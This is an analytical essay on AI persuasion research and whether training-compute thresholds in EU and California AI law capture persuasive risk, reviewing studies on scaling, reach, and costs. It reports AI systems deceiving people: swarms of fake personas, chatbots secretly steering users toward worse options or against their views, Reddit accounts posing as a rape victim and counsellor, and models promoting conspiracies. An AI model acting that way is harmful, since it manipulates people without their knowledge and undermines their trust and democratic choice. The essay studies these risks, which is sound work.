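Persuasion experiments test one message or one conversation at a time, but a future AI system might run an entire influence operation. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that control many online personas, each with a lasting identity and a memory of past exchanges. The agents pursue a common goal in different voices, watch how people respond and adjust their approach, with little human supervision. The danger the paper stresses most is false consensus, in which people change their minds because a view seems popular among many independent strangers, even if no single post is especially convincing.

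Defenders can argue that running an influence operation takes much more general ability than persuading someone in a chat. An agent would have to choose communities to infiltrate, keep hundreds of identities consistent and recover when a platform closes its accounts. Larger models have a clearer advantage in this kind of long-range planning and software use than they do in persuasion. If only frontier models can do it, a compute threshold covers the right models, and testing them would give regulators warning before cheaper models can do it too.

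But a swarm can use different models for different tasks. A capable model could plan the campaign while hundreds of copies of a small one do the writing, so only a fraction of the work would need frontier ability. The capable model might also be open-weight, like Llama-3.1-405B. The threshold gives regulators a reason to examine such a model before its release, but once the weights are public, no provider can stop a swarm from using it.

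The forecast of AI swarms is also a warning about what people could build, not a measurement of how much compute they would need. A good test would be to have agents built on models of different sizes run the same campaign on a simulated social network. If the small models failed at planning and the large ones succeeded, defenders of compute thresholds would have a strong argument. But that argument would support the EU's law much more than California's, which doesn't count manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

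### What the defence has to concede

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, discuss whether regulators should set separate thresholds for particular fields, such as biology, and propose two tests for doing so. Training compute must be strongly related to risk in that field, and the number of people able to cross the threshold must be small enough to regulate. They were unsure whether biology passes. Persuasion through single messages and conversations appears to fail both tests, since compute makes little difference and almost anyone can tune a small model.

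They also accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and say that other kinds of regulation partly deal with these. This is less reassuring for influence operations than for, say, biased hiring software. A regulator can inspect a known company that uses AI to sort applicants, but the people behind an influence operation try to stay hidden.

Someone can accept this and still support keeping the thresholds. If the EU repealed its 10^25 FLOP rule, OpenAI would no longer have to assess GPT-4o for systemic risks, but it would be no harder for a propagandist to fine-tune Llama at home.

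## The case that reach, not persuasive skill, limits influence

A propagandist who fine-tunes Llama at home still has to find people who will talk to it. On the third view, that reach limits influence, most AI persuasion fails at this step. Chatbots argue well, but few people choose to be argued with, so a propagandist gains little from a larger model and not much more from a cheaper one. Whether compute thresholds cover persuasive models would then make little difference to influence operations.

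Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have signed up to listen and probably don't hold their views very strongly. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran some of the experiments, accept that the long, information-filled exchanges that persuade best may also be the hardest to get in real life.

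Proponents of this view accept that the models are skilled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that frontier models moved opinions about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, notes that the debaters matched the AI once the researchers had coached them and limited the AI to the same number of words per message. Much of the AI's lead therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available, which matters little if people stop reading after a sentence.

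Linch nevertheless places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, and gives more weight to AI's faint real-world effects than to the experiments. This is debatable, because successful covert persuasion would leave few traces. Tadepalli looks for traces in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But many things affect an election, and the ads may have reduced the Republicans' losses. The result is also weak evidence about chatbots, which, unlike ads, can argue back.

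### Multiplying reach by effect

The argument is easier to judge as arithmetic:

Opinion change = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share that lasts

Suppose an operation puts a chatbot in front of a million people and 1 per cent of them have a conversation with it. The chatbot has a persuasive effect of 6 points, about what Llama-3.1-8B manages without persuasion training, and 40 per cent of the effect is left after a month. The total is

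1,000,000 × 0.01 × 6 × 0.4 = 24,000 points

That averages 0.024 points per person across the million people, on a 0–100 scale. The operators could make the chatbot 3 points more persuasive, roughly the gain the reward model gave Llama-3.1-8B, or get ten times as many people to talk to it.

| Case | Share who engage | Effect per conversation | Average change after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 6 points | 0.024 points |
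| More persuasive chatbot | 1% | 9 points | 0.036 points |
| Tenfold engagement | 10% | 6 points | 0.24 points |
| Both | 10% | 9 points | 0.36 points |

The better chatbot increases the result by 50%, while the extra engagement multiplies it by ten. To match that through skill alone, the chatbot would have to move people by 60 points, but someone who starts in the middle of the scale can move at most 50.

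Doubling engagement has the same effect in the formula as doubling any other factor, so each factor's importance depends on how much it can vary in practice. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. The chatbot experiments fit this pattern. The best model in the conversation study, at 11.8 points, was only about twice as persuasive as an untuned Llama-3.1-8B.

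Persistence doesn't vary much either. The 40 per cent in the example is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, so even a chatbot whose effect never faded would have only about two and a half times as much effect after a month. How much of the effect survives until an election a year away is unknown, but an operation targeting a particular vote would hold its conversations close to polling day.

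The formula treats the factors as independent, but they may not be. People who agree to argue about politics with a chatbot may be easier or harder to persuade than those who refuse. A more entertaining chatbot might also attract more people and hold them for longer, so skill would increase engagement as well as the persuasive effect. Experiments that pay everyone to take part can't measure a chatbot's skill at attracting and holding people.

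### How many people agree to talk

Most studies of AI persuasion require participants to see the persuasive message, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) instead let people choose, buying ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot, and another 29 wrote one and left.

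A version of the ad that offered participants no payment produced 55 conversations for about $200. Each conversation cost $3.68, of which running the model accounted for around 5 cents and recruiting the participant for almost all the rest. A free model would have reduced the bill by little more than 1 per cent. A small self-hosted model still lets its user avoid a provider's supervision, but its lower running cost hardly matters.

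Chen and colleagues also ran two survey experiments alongside their ads, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. On one question, whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The effect of a video of a teacher faded at a similar rate, so the fading isn't unique to AI.

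From these figures, the researchers estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video ads. The assumptions behind this comparison favour chatbots. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in a survey would remain when it ran on YouTube. The median answer was 14 per cent, but they used the lowest, 1 per cent, and assumed that the chatbot would lose none of its effect. With the median answer, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Ads are also easier to scale. A month of YouTube ads can reach 42 million people, while Prolific, the research platform that supplied the cheapest chatbot conversations, has about 110,000 active users in the United States.

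Evidence from a real campaign is more limited but similar. Tadepalli cites one that used a chatbot to text voters in 2026. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which comes to two or three voters in every thousand texted. Those few gave the chatbot far more time than people give an ad. But CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes such texts as a way to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to change their minds.

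All these people knew they were dealing with a campaign or a chatbot. An influence operation's chatbot could instead pose as a fellow voter and reply to people's posts, which might get more of them to answer. Chen and colleagues' 0.9 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to a stranger online, though it is a good one for open invitations.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that people already use for other things could reach them without an invitation and favor one side whenever politics came up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this in a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot,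 and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overt debate.

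The gap most likely arose because the covert chatbot seldom had a chance to persuade. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go weeks without mentioning economic policy, whereas the overt conversation was entirely about it. Even when the topic came up, a chatbot hiding its purpose had to answer the user's actual question, which left limited room for persuasive facts. That limit matters because facts account for most of a chatbot's persuasive effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) compares several versions of a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories, and only removing its facts clearly made it less persuasive.

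Timing probably helped the overt conversation too. It came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade, while some of the covert chatbot's influence may have faded before the end. But timing can't explain the whole gap. If the overt effect shrank to 40 per cent of its size, as in the conversation study, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times the covert effect.

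Secrecy is a less convincing explanation. Telling participants in *Just the Facts* that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Hidden steering can also work well when people ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Advisers with secret instructions to promote a worse option raised by five to eight times the odds that people would prefer it. Those people had brought the chatbot a question and probably had no settled answer, whereas Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy and may hardly have raised it.

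Kalla's experiment leaves several possibilities open. It covered only one economic policy. If the three groups were roughly equal, each had about a thousand people, which makes an effect of 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero or from an effect twice as large. A company that secretly adjusted a popular chatbot would also already have an audience. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for the main chatbots in March 2025, and a one-point shift among that many people would change the views of more than a million. Only the company that runs such a chatbot, or someone who had broken into its systems, could do this, not a low-resource propagandist with a tuned Llama. A compute threshold is more likely to cover the company than the propagandist.

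The design also can't show what fake people on social media might achieve, so 0.034 is not an estimate of what an AI swarm would do. Kalla's participants used a single chatbot that didn't raise the topic itself, whereas the swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about would raise it themselves, while posing as many different people.

### Close elections and chosen audiences

A small average effect can still decide a close election. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their paid ad to 130 million American adults would lead to 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 changed votes. Florida decided the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes out of almost six million. At the rate Chen and colleagues estimate, an operation that reached six million people would gain about 2,600 votes. At $53 per vote, it would pay roughly $140,000, a small budget for a campaign, let alone a government.

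The calculation makes assumptions that favor the chatbot. It counts a vote whenever someone comes to support a policy, but a person who warms to lower tuition fees for immigrants may still vote for the same party as before. The ads also came from a university, which people trust more than an unknown sender. The operators would have to guess which state would be close and get a political ad past Meta's checks. Still, an operation with low engagement can do harm when the margin is a few hundred votes. The quality of the model also matters in such a race, because a chatbot that is 50% more persuasive would gain 3,900 votes instead of 2,600.

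Targeting might offer a way around low engagement. One form of it is tailoring the argument to the listener, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested with three methods. All three gave the model a participant's views and reasons, and two also gave details such as age and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method ever added more than one point.

The other is choosing whom to approach. In the worked example, 10,000 of the million people were willing to talk. If the operators could find a group of 100,000 that contained all 10,000, the share who engage would rise tenfold, the number reached would fall tenfold, and the total change in opinion would be the same. They would save nine tenths of their advertising budget, which matters to a low-resource actor. But targeting increases the total change in opinion only if it frees money to reach new people, or if it picks out those whose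 minds are easier to change.

### Harm from a few people

The formula adds up individual shifts, so 10,000 people who each move 6 points count the same as 600 people who each move 100. That may be reasonable for an election, but the 600 are more worrying when the outcome is harassment, political violence or refusal of medical treatment. They would also barely change an average taken across the whole population.

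Chatbots can make people more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models told to promote the theory raised belief in it substantially, and participants rated them as more informative than the models that argued against it. Telling a model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every time. Someone who runs a model at home can leave out that instruction and train away the refusals, so the third view is a weaker answer to worries about small models for this kind of harm. But the promoted theories had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, so people who are persuaded may not spread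 the theories.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes. The experiments again used recruited participants, so the share of people willing to have such conversations still limits total influence.

Another objection is that the formula counts a single conversation and so leaves out repetition. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) cites research on the power of repeated messages and recent long-term studies in which media did influence attitudes and behaviour. Eight weeks is short by comparison, and Kalla's covert chatbot may not have repeated its messages often.

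Some harms don't require persuasion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) agrees with the third view on public opinion. It predicts that most people will keep reading little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain difficult to achieve. It predicts that AI will matter more by making it easier for weaker actors to produce content and monitor people. A cheap model is useful for both, even if it is unpersuasive.

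### The Reddit test

Some people do ask to be argued with online. Users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to comments that change or seriously challenge their view. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), says they did so out of concern that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion on a large scale.

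In about four months the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is one delta for every 13 comments. Linch reports that this put the AI at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. The people who replied did so without being paid or shown an ad.

The researchers had not asked the forum or its users for permission, and the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after an outcry. Reddit let the forum's moderators release the AI comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyses how those comments used claimed identities and authority. Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, since real manipulators will lie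 too. That is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people who came for an honest argument were unknowingly made test subjects.

The lies also make the result harder to interpret. A comment from a supposed rape victim may win a delta because of who seems to be speaking, regardless of how good the argument is. The experiment had no control group that saw no comment, so deltas don't measure a persuasive effect. They also don't show whether the person still held the new view a month later.

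Even so, the test is the best counterexample to the claim that AI can't find an audience. Strangers read the accounts' comments and said they had been affected, though the numbers were small. At one delta for every 13 comments, an operation would need about 740,000 comments to earn 57,000 deltas, one for each vote in Chen and colleagues' estimate. A small model could write that many comments cheaply, but far too few people on r/ChangeMyView ask to hear the other side.

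## Whether more training compute makes a model more persuasive

The dispute between critics and defenders of compute thresholds depends on how many points of persuasive effect a model gains when its training compute rises tenfold. A small gain would make compute a poor guide to persuasiveness, while a large one would mean that the models above a threshold are the most persuasive. The two large studies by Hackenburg and colleagues support figures from about 0.3 to 3 points, depending on which models one compares and how one measures their size.

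### Static messages

The models in the static-message study ranged from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the largest models and the leading commercial ones in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned all the open-weight models on the same data so that differences in post-training wouldn't distort the comparison. Each model generated 30 of the 720 messages, and a message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points.

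The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, gives a slope of 1.26 points (95 per cent interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count. For a tenfold increase in parameters, that is

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

The preprint describes this as sharply diminishing returns, which any logarithmic relation has. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds as much persuasion as going from 70 to 700 billion, though the second step adds ten times as many parameters. Diminishing returns still allow further gains, and 2.9 points is a sizeable gain when the average effect is under 6.

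The laws' thresholds are set in compute, so the gain of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters has to be converted. If two models train on the same amount of text, the one with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute is also 2.9 points. If the developer increases the text in proportion to the parameters, the larger model takes a hundred times the compute, and the gain per tenfold increase in compute falls to about 1.5 points.

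The fitted line also seems to clash with the study's direct comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI had not disclosed the size of their models, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, and found similar results when they assumed a trillion. Between 7 and 300 billion parameters, the line implies a gap of

1.26 × ln(300 ÷ 7) ≈ 4.7 points

Yet Qwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was not significantly less persuasive than either commercial model.

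Both results can be true, partly because comparing two models is much noisier than fitting a line through 24. With about 800 readers per model, and answers as spread out as in the nuclear power example, chance could move the gap between two models by 2.4 points in either direction. Random variation in the 30 messages each model produced would add to that, so a real gap of 2 or 3 points could easily have gone undetected. Models of the same size also differed by about a point, and Qwen1.5-7B may be more persuasive than most models its size.

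The other likely reason is that the smallest models make the line steeper. Several of them could barely write a coherent message, so they persuaded almost nobody, and going from incoherent to competent probably adds more persuasiveness than any later improvement. The researchers looked for a bend in the line and found no evidence of one, but with only 24 noisy estimates, they could have missed a moderate one.

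Their analysis of why size helped fits this explanation. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive. After the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores, so if this explanation is right, a larger model would be little more persuasive.

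That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the slope. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and size and score rise together so closely that it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. The score also stops at 3, so a competent message and a brilliant one can receive the same score. The version published in the journal *PNAS* is worded more cautiously than the preprint. The models, messages and participants are the same, but "barely more persuasive" has become "only slightly more persuasive", the title no longer mentions a law, and competence at the task is now a "potential" explanation.

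The slope also varied by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, a tenfold increase in parameters adds between 0.9 and 4.9 points on about two thirds of issues. Model size made little difference to how persuasive messages about affirmative action were, and much more difference for messages about veterans' healthcare. A regulator who tested models on only one or two issues could therefore misjudge how much size affects persuasiveness.

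### Live conversations

The conversation study, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured model size directly in compute. Its three experiments involved 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Across 17 models without any training for persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13) per tenfold increase in compute.

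That figure mixes models that developers had post-trained in different ways, so the researchers also measured the slope for open-weight models that they had tuned themselves on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. For these models, the slope was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). The table shows eight of them, with rounded compute figures.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
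|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7 × 10^21 | 1.24 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 6 × 10^22 | 3.07 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 2 × 10^23 | 5.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 × 10^23 | 5.24 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 8 × 10^23 | 7.35 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1 × 10^24 | 6.26 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 × 10^24 | 7.95 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 4 × 10^25 | 8.70 |

The gains are again steepest at low levels of compute. From Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B, compute rises about 23-fold and the persuasive effect grows by 4.2 points. From Qwen1.5-7B to Llama-3.1-405B, compute rises more than 200-fold, but the effect grows by only 3.3 points. A flexible curve predicted these models' effects slightly better than a straight line did, but not by enough for the researchers to prefer it.

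Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen1.5-32B took almost the same compute to train and had the same tuning, yet Qwen1.5-32B was 2.1 points more persuasive, which complicates any attempt to regulate persuasion by compute. Qwen1.5-32B has four times as many parameters, whereas Llama-3.1-8B was trained on nearly four times as much text. If other pairs showed the same pattern, parameters would matter more for persuasion than compute does. One pair from two families isn't enough to establish that, especially as Qwen1.5-72B was less persuasive than Qwen1.5-32B.

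Among models with their developers' own post-training, such as GPT-4o, the slope was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This is the critics' best evidence, but it doesn't show that compute makes no difference. The estimate comes from seven models spanning about two and a half orders of magnitude, and the interval includes both a decline and a slope as steep as the one for the uniformly tuned models. The difference between the two slopes was statistically significant, though, so post-training probably does obscure the relation between compute and persuasiveness.

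The third experiment compared four frontier models directly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.76 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.51) and Grok-3 (9.05), although the researchers estimate that those two models took about five and twelve times as much compute to train. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came last, at 8.62. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 matched the older GPT-4o at 8.45 points with about a fifteenth of the compute. Qwen1.5-72B shows the effect of post-training most clearly, because the study tested two versions of the same pre-trained model. Alibaba's chat version scored 8.68 points, while the version the researchers tuned scored 6.26.

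Without the conversations in which a reward model chose the replies, the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is 3.15 points. The change in post-training therefore had about the same effect as Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute (3.19 points). They report a larger effect than that, but their figure of 3.50 points includes the reward-model conversations. A gain of 3.15 points is still remarkable for what was, as far as outsiders know, an update to an existing model.

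### Facts as the likely mechanism

Whether the slope will stay shallow depends on what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute persuasiveness to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. They randomly gave each chatbot one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values or to supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

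Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions, and 75 per cent among models with their developers' own post-training. An instruction to supply facts can change a chatbot's tone as well as its number of claims, so these figures don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but they are consistent with the results for GPT-4o. When told to supply facts, the newer version made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, and its advantage over the older version grew.

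If this explanation is right, persuasiveness could keep rising with general ability. A more capable model can recall more facts, choose the ones that answer a particular objection and fit them into a coherent case. It may also be better at finding relevant facts on the web. The shallow slope among the frontier models of early 2025 would then be a poor guide to how persuasive later models will be.

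But information density also seems easy to copy. Anyone can tell a chatbot to use facts, and a small model can produce long replies at least as fast as a large one. The facts don't have to be true either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the June 2026 study of AI against human persuaders, found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and that participants were largely unable to tell them apart. In the conversation study, larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same. A small model's weaker knowledge may therefore mainly cause errors that people don't notice.

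More facts also seem to bring diminishing returns. In the June 2026 study, the AI normally made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human debaters' messages, it made about 12 and was 4.2 points less persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have made it about 7.5 points less persuasive. The two studies differ in other ways, but the June study also found that persuasion closely tracked the logarithm of the number of claims (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). In that pattern, going from 10 claims to 20 helps as much as going from 20 to 40, and people can read only a limited number of claims in a conversation.

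### Experiments on newer models

The June 2026 study shows how persuasive recent frontier models are, but not how much of that comes from compute. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In its first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, 8.2 points more than ordinary people did in the first. Participants could also give away a £1 bonus, and the AI persuaded them to give Save the Children nearly 15 pence more of it than professional fundraisers did. The AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later.

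All six models in the study were frontier models with their developers' own post-training: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Claude, ranks the two Claude models first, followed by those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Without small models or reliable compute figures, that ranking can't show how persuasiveness changes with training compute. The 13.9 points is higher than GPT-4o's 11.76 a year earlier, but the later study told every model to supply facts, used different issues and had longer conversations, and these differences could account for the whole gain.

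*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also compared models from different developers, in two experiments with 19,145 people on immigrants' tuition fees and the minimum wage. It measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Claude came first and Grok last on both issues, which suggests that the differences between models weren't just due to the topic.

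The researchers credit the growth in persuasiveness to recent gains in general ability. They point out that the newer chatbots were clearly more persuasive than campaign adverts, whereas an older one had only matched them. But newer models differ from older ones in post-training as well as compute, so compute may not explain this trend over time. The experiments included no small models, so they can't show whether those improved just as much.

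Their results also challenge the idea that models persuade by supplying facts. Instructing models to supply information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Across conversations, persuasion had almost no association with visible use of sources and numbers, but a strong one with urging people to take a concrete action. That analysis rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims, and models may urge action more when people are already being persuaded. Still, the instruction that worked best in one study made a leading model less persuasive in another, so adding facts won't necessarily make every model more persuasive.

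Combining the studies into one scaling curve would not solve the problem. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The choice of model, the conversation design and the topic together explained about 82 per cent of the variation between studies. That figure is uncertain because it rests on so few estimates, but it is a good reason not to attribute differences between experiments to compute when the experiments also varied in other ways.

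*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) tested how small and large AI models influence each other. Larger models were more influential on average, but this advantage disappeared in mixed groups. In those groups, small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as large ones, while small Qwen models had little influence on large ones. These results are only weak evidence about human audiences, because language models don't respond to arguments as people do.

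All these slopes measure changes in opinion, which may not predict changes in action. The 17,950 responses in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* include people's decisions on whether to sign real petitions. Conversations with AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Across combinations of model and instruction, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on signing. Supplying facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. With only 15 combinations in the first experiment and eight in the second, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, a campaign that wants signatures or donations from people who already agree with it can't rely on the opinion slope to choose a model.

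### Judging the word "weak"

When models try to change people's opinions in conversation, the most useful single estimate is that each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 1.6 points to their effect. Hackenburg and colleagues took 10.6 points as the typical effect of a frontier model, so ten times the compute would make such a model about 15 per cent more persuasive. "Weak" is a fair description of that gain, because a training run at 10^25 FLOP already costs tens of millions of dollars and developers would be unlikely to spend ten times as much for the added persuasiveness alone.

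The gains from more compute still add up, however. Llama-3.1-405B took about 5,000 times as much compute as Qwen1.5-0.5B and was seven times as persuasive. The legal thresholds range from 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, that thousandfold range adds 4.8 points, nearly as much as Llama-3.1-8B's whole effect. Large models are generally more persuasive than small ones, but some small models come close to some large ones because post-training and other differences between models often affect persuasiveness as much as one or two tenfold increases in compute.

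It is also unsafe to extend the curve far beyond the data. The uniformly tuned models stop at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and above that the evidence comes from a few commercial models with uncertain compute figures. Hackenburg and colleagues mention possible psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, which would flatten the curve. A new ability, such as keeping up an argument over months, could make it steeper.

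### What follows at three different slopes

Which slope to use depends on the question. For a regulator who wants to know whether the commercial models with the most compute are also the most persuasive, the relevant slope is the one for developers' own models, where the best estimate is 0.3, with large uncertainty. For estimating what a propagandist would gain by applying the same tuning to a bigger model, the relevant slope is 1.8, which was measured with post-training held constant. The static messages imply a slope of roughly 3 if models differ in parameters but are trained on the same amount of text.

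| Gain per tenfold compute | Gain from 100 times the compute | Gain from 1,000 times the compute | Compute increase worth as much as the GPT-4o update (3.15 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.9 points | About 30 billion times |
| 1.6 points | 3.2 points | 4.8 points | About 90 times |
| 3 points | 6 points | 9 points | About 11 times |

If persuasiveness rose by only 0.3 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, compute would be of little use for predicting how persuasive a model is. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be only 0.6 points more persuasive than Llama-3.1-8B with similar post-training, a difference that most experiments couldn't detect. The critics' first premise would be right, and defenders of compute thresholds would have to justify them entirely by other dangers. But governments and companies with the largest models would also have little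 persuasive advantage over anyone else.

At 1.6 points, the same gap is 3.4 points, which would make the larger model over 50% more persuasive than Llama-3.1-8B, which starts from about 6 points. Ranking models by compute would then be right on average but often wrong in individual cases, as it is for the two versions of GPT-4o. The critics could still say that thresholds miss persuasive models, but not that scale is irrelevant. A regulator who cared about persuasion would have to test models for it both above and below the threshold.

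If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 3 points of persuasion, the critics' first premise fails. The model at 10^26 FLOP would be about twice as persuasive as Llama-3.1-8B, and a compute threshold would be a decent first filter for finding the most persuasive models. Large developers' lead would also be hard to close with cheap tuning, since a reward model added only about 3 points to Llama-3.1-8B, the same gain as one tenfold increase in compute.

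Llama-3.1-8B's effect of about 6 points was measured, so it doesn't depend on which of the three slopes is correct. If 6 points is enough to cause harm, the EU's 10^25 threshold exempts a harmful model even at the steepest slope.

The argument about reach also holds if each tenfold increase in compute adds 3 points. A propagandist with a thousand times the compute could raise the effect of each conversation from 6 points to 15, which is two and a half times as much, but getting ten times as many people to talk to the small model would change more opinions.

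## Whether a cheap model can match a frontier model

Critics of compute thresholds argue that cheap post-training can make a small model about as persuasive as a frontier one. Their best evidence comes from the conversation study, in which a reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The result is sound, but the system cost more than Llama-3.1-8B's size suggests and depended on a large AI company.

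### The reward-model experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues ran this experiment in March and April 2025 with British adults, on 697 political issues. They prepared four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, which is fifty times larger. The first version had only ordinary chat training, the second was also trained to imitate persuasive conversations, the third used the reward model to choose its replies, and the fourth combined both methods. About 1,600 people talked to each version of the small model and 3,200 to each version of the large one. Others talked to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and a control group chatted about harmless topics such as dogs or office work.

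For every reply, the reward model chose among 12 drafts by predicting how far each would move the participant's opinion by the end of the conversation. Participants sent the small model about five messages each, so it wrote nearly 60 drafts per conversation and sent about five of them.

| Persuasive effect (points) | Chat training only | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
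| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
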